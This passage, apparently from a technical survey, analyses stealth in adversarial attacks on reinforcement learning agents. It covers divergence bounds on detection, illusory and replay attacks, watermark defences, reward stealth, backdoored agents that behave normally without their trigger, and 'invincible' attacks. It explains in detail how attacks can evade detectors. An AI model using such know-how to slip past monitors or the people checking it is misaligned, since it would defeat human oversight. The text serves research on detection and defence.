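As in the proof of Cachin's bound, the divergence between the detector's yes-or-no answers is at most *D*. If the chance of a yes is *p* in one case and *q* in the other, the divergence is also at least 2(*p* − *q*)² by Pinsker's inequality, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives for yes-or-no outcomes. So 2(*p* − *q*)² ≤ *D*, and rearranging gives the bound.

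With *D* = 0.02, the gap is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points, so a detector that flags 3% of normal episodes can flag at most 13% of attacked ones. Cachin's more exact formula lowers this limit to about 8%. The bound also applies to a person who only looks at the data. It holds for either order of the two distributions, so a researcher can use the smaller divergence.

Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, write the same bound as a lower limit of 1 − √(*D*/2) on the sum of the false alarm rate and the miss rate. At 2 nats and above, this limit is zero or negative, so it excludes nothing. They also give a second lower limit, ½e^(−*D*), which is tighter above about 1.6 nats. At 3 nats, the two error rates must still add up to at least 2.5%.

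Evidence adds up over steps, so an attack that leaves 0.0002 nats of it at every step has a *D* of 0.02 nats after 100 steps and 2 nats after 10,000.

The divergence must also cover all the sensors together. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses one divergence for an operator who tests all measurements jointly and another for an operator who tests each measurement separately. An attack with zero joint divergence passes every separate test, but an attack can pass every separate test and still have nonzero joint divergence. Suppose two thermometers in a room always agree, and each shows "warm" half the time. If an attacker makes each show "warm" or "cold" with equal probability, independently of the other, each looks normal by itself, but the two disagree half the time.

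A low detection rate does not imply a small divergence. Suppose an attacker shows a physically impossible reading in one episode out of 1,000 and otherwise does nothing. The divergence of attacked from normal data, *D*(*Q*‖*P*), is infinite. Yet the largest gap any detector can achieve between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate is the total variation distance, which here is 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. Patil and colleagues use KL divergence because the error rates of the best possible test are generally hard to calculate, but they warn that it may be a poor measure over short periods.

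Passing one particular test implies still less, even if the test comes with a proof. The detector in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* averages the deviations from the Bellman equation for each state and action, and raises an alarm if any average exceeds (1 + γ)*e*, where *e* is an upper limit on the errors in the learned values. Its guarantee covers only attacks whose false dynamics change the expected value of every action in every state by more than twice that threshold. With γ = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.19 and the change must exceed 0.38.

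Suppose a corridor leads to the left room 90% of the time and to the right room 10% of the time, and both rooms have the same value to the agent. An attacker who swaps these probabilities doesn't change any values, so this detector cannot find the attack. A detector that counted how often the agent reached each room would find it within a few trips.

### Small changes and normal statistics

In an environment without randomness, such as CartPole once its starting state is set, even a tiny movement that the dynamics could not produce proves an attack, so a small perturbation can have infinite divergence.

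Noise can hide a small perturbation only if the perturbed readings have nearly the same distribution as normal ones. Suppose a sensor's errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If an attacker adds 0.1σ to every reading, the KL divergence between the attacked and normal distributions is 0.005 nats per reading, so with four readings a detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most 10 percentage points. Rounding every reading to the nearest multiple of 0.2σ also changes it by at most 0.1σ, but this is easy to detect because normal readings almost never fall exactly on those multiples.

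Patil and colleagues give a similar example for signals that an observer records continuously. If an attacker makes the natural noise even slightly stronger or weaker, a detector can identify the change with certainty. It divides the recording into shorter and shorter intervals and adds up the squared changes in the signal, and the total approaches a value that reveals the exact noise level. But pushing the signal steadily in one direction leaves only limited evidence. For example, a push of 0.2 for one unit of time, against noise of strength 1, gives 0.02 nats.

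Conversely, a large perturbation can have zero divergence. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin, and an agent sees the result through a camera and earns one point for naming the side that came up. The agent never sees its points. An attacker who swaps heads and tails in every picture makes the agent wrong every time. The perturbation is as large as the game allows, but the divergence is zero because heads still appears in half the pictures. The swapped states and mirrored CartPole positions of the illusory attacks work the same way.

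Showing only plausible observations does not give statistical stealth either. *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures* (Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the work on illusory attacks, required only that the observed sequence have a probability above some threshold under the victim's model of the world. For the sensor that normally reads "clear" 90% of the time, with independent readings, a run of 100 "clear" readings is the most probable sequence of that length, so it passes any threshold that a real sequence could pass. But it occurs in only about one in 38,000 normal runs, so if an attacker always shows it, a detector that flags only this sequence catches every attack and hardly ever raises a false alarm.

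### When the observer sees the true rewards

Like the illusory attack on the game with two starting states, the attack on the coin game stays hidden only if the agent never sees its points.

The same is true in general. Suppose the observer's data include the true rewards, and let *D* be the divergence of all these data together. The observer can now calculate the return, so if *D* is zero, the attack leaves the distribution of returns unchanged, and therefore also the expected return. If *D* is above zero and returns lie between 0 and *R*, then

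|*J*ᵣ(π′) − *J*ᵣ(π)| ≤ *R*√(*D*/2)

To see why, suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever the return exceeds some value *x*. By the detection bound, the attack changes the chance of an alarm by at most √(*D*/2). The expected return is the integral of this chance over *x* from 0 to *R*, so the attack changes it by at most *R*√(*D*/2).

If returns lie between 0 and 500 and the divergence is 0.02 nats, an attack can lower the victim's average return by at most 50 points. The perfect illusory attack on CartPole lowered the average return from 500 to 30. If an observer saw the rewards, a 470-point drop would require a divergence of at least 1.77 nats per episode. Some detector would then have a detection rate at least 94 percentage points above its false alarm rate after a single episode.

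An attack that raises or lowers the expected return therefore cannot have perfect statistical stealth against an observer who sees the true rewards. An attack that raises the return goes undetected by such an observer only if the observer ignores improvements. The same result applies to the safety cost if the observer can see it.

An attack with almost perfect stealth, by contrast, can destroy the whole return. Suppose a trading agent has a 1% chance of earning 10,000 points in each episode and otherwise earns nothing, so its expected return is 100. An attacker who removes every payout reduces this to zero, but *D*(*Q*‖*P*) is only 0.01 nats per episode. Even without an attack, the agent would go 300 episodes without a payout about 5% of the time. The bound allows this much damage because *R* is 100 times the expected return.

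Russo and Proutiere show how to calculate the trade-off between damage and detectability for a particular task when the attacker changes actions. Their victim calculates its own reward, so its data already include the reward. For any target level of average reward, a linear program considers the attacks that push the victim down to that level or lower and finds the one with the smallest upper bound on the information rate, which is treated as the hardest to detect. A developer can use the result to compare policies and choose one for which serious damage is easy to detect.

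The general limit on the damage is proportional to the largest change that swapping an action can make to the next-state probabilities. This limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the constant of proportionality is 19,800 times the largest single reward, although the total return can never exceed 100 times that reward. The limit is therefore informative only when the change in probabilities is less than about 0.005.

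### Equal averages and equal behaviour

Reward stealth concerns the average return, which can stay the same even when the rewards change in obvious ways. Suppose a robot earns 100 points in every episode, and under attack it earns 0 or 200 with equal probability. The expected return is still 100, but the first attacked episode reveals the attack. An attack can be detectable even if it leaves the return of every episode unchanged. If the robot normally earns all its points in the first half of an episode, an attacker could delay them to the second half, and anyone who checks the rewards at each step would notice.

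The distribution of rewards can also change while the average reward at each step stays the same. Greenberg and Mannor found that in a simulated running robot, rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated. An attack that changed only these correlations would leave every average unchanged, so their tests for falling rewards might miss it even though it would have a positive divergence.

An attack that leaves the distribution of the full reward sequence unchanged also leaves the distribution of returns and the expected return unchanged, but the reverse implications do not hold.

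A similar relationship holds between an agent's actions and its return. In a proof about backdoors in agents, *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) bounds the difference in return between two policies. The bound contains the square root of the KL divergence between their actions, plus a term that accumulates over the steps. If both are small, the two policies have nearly the same return. But two delivery robots that take different routes of equal length also have the same return, and anyone watching can easily tell them apart. A backdoored agent with a normal return may therefore still behave unusually when the trigger is absent.

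*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward-preserving attack" for attacks that help train robust agents without making the task impossible. Suppose the best possible return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack allowed. A reward-preserving attack with a setting of 0.5 must leave at least half of that gap within reach, so an agent that has adapted to the attack can still earn 60. An agent that has not adapted may earn far less, and its losses could be obvious, so preserving reward in this sense does not imply reward stealth.

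### Knowledge from outside the data

The detection bound applies to a person only if *D* includes everything the person knows. For example, recorded footage of a sunny car park may match the camera's normal output perfectly, but a guard who has just come in from the rain knows the footage is false.

Engineers can give a control system private knowledge of this kind. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) add a random signal, called a watermark, to a machine's commands to expose attackers who replay old sensor data. Suppose the watermark is a small nudge left or right at each step, and the sensors show it clearly. Replayed data contain the response to old nudges, so they match the new ones only half the time, and match ten in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. The replayed data could therefore have zero divergence from normal sensor data and still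 be detectable when compared with the watermark. Because the nudges also disturb the machine, Liu, Mo and colleagues look for the best compromise between control performance and detection.

A watermark does not expose a perfect illusory attack, because the attacker simulates the correct response to every command, including the small change the watermark adds. Detecting the attack requires reality feedback, which comes from sensors the attacker does not control, such as accelerometers inside a rescue robot whose cameras have been compromised.

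People can also miss information that is in the data. Changing the last binary digit of every pixel is invisible, but it could break a pattern that a program checks, so imperceptibility does not imply a small divergence. Zero divergence does not imply imperceptibility either. It guarantees only that a picture is as unsuspicious as a normal one, and someone who sees the original beside it would notice that the attacker had changed a coin from heads to tails.

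### Attacks that work even when the victim knows

Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, call an attack "invincible" if it harms a victim who knows about it and knows the probabilities that the attacker uses. Stealth concerns whether the victim can tell that an attack is happening, while invincibility concerns whether that knowledge would help. The coin game shows that the two are independent:

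| What the camera shows | Normal distribution? | Expected points per toss, unaware agent | Expected points per toss, agent that knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true side | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Always the opposite side | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| The true or the opposite side, at random | Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always heads | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Always reversing the picture is stealthy, but an agent that knows the rule can name the opposite side and win every time. Always showing heads is easy to detect but impossible to counter, because the picture no longer depends on the coin. Reversing the picture at random is both stealthy and impossible to counter.

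Lu and colleagues apply this idea to training. Before the victim starts to learn, the attacker replaces the true dynamics of the environment with false ones chosen at random, so the victim learns little or nothing about the true dynamics. The victim then chooses the policy that is best on average, given what it knows. Suppose every possible environment has its own best policy, and using any other policy in that environment loses at least *m*. If the victim's best guess about the true environment is wrong with probability *w*, its expected loss is at least *m* × *w*. With two equally likely environments and no information, *w* is 1/2.

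In an example with three states and two possible environments, the expected loss was 3.84, or about 44.3% of the value without an attack. This percentage depends on the rewards and could be much smaller if one policy worked well under both sets of dynamics.

In this example, the victim encounters each set of dynamics as often as it would without an attack, so the attack also has statistical stealth. The definition does not require statistical stealth, since the attacker may use false dynamics that could never be real. Lu and colleagues minimise the information that the false environment gives about the true one, whereas an illusory attack limits the divergence between false and normal observations.

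### Five attacks under each definition

The table applies the definitions to five attacks on agents. The noise, the patch and the illusory attack are all meant to lower the return, and the illusory attack is the one that mirrors CartPole. "Yes" means that the attack is designed to meet the definition, though real versions can fall short, as the reward-raising attack did in two of six tasks. Entries marked "Depends" state what the answer depends on, and a dash means that the definition does not apply. Detectors have access only to observations and actions, except where a row mentions true rewards.

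| Definition | Noise within a budget | Visible patch | Reward-raising attack | Backdoor | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small perturbation | Yes | Depends (norm) | Yes | Depends (trigger) | No |
| Looks the same beside the original | Depends (budget) | No | Depends (budget) | Depends (trigger) | No |
| Looks normal by itself | Depends (budget) | Depends (surroundings) | Depends (budget) | Depends (trigger) | Yes |
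| Automated detector does not flag it | Depends (detector) | Depends (detector) | Depends (detector) | Depends (detector) | Yes |
| Expected return does not fall | No | No | Yes | Depends (planted action) | No |
| Rewards stay consistent during learning | – | – | – | Depends (poisoning method) | – |
| Normal performance without the trigger | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Small divergence in observations and actions | Depends (natural noise) | No | Depends (natural noise) | Depends (how often the trigger appears) | Yes |
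| Zero divergence when true rewards are visible | No | No | No | Depends (whether the trigger appears) | No |
| Long delay before an alarm | Depends (natural noise) | Depends (detector) | Depends (natural noise) | Depends (how often the trigger appears) | Yes |
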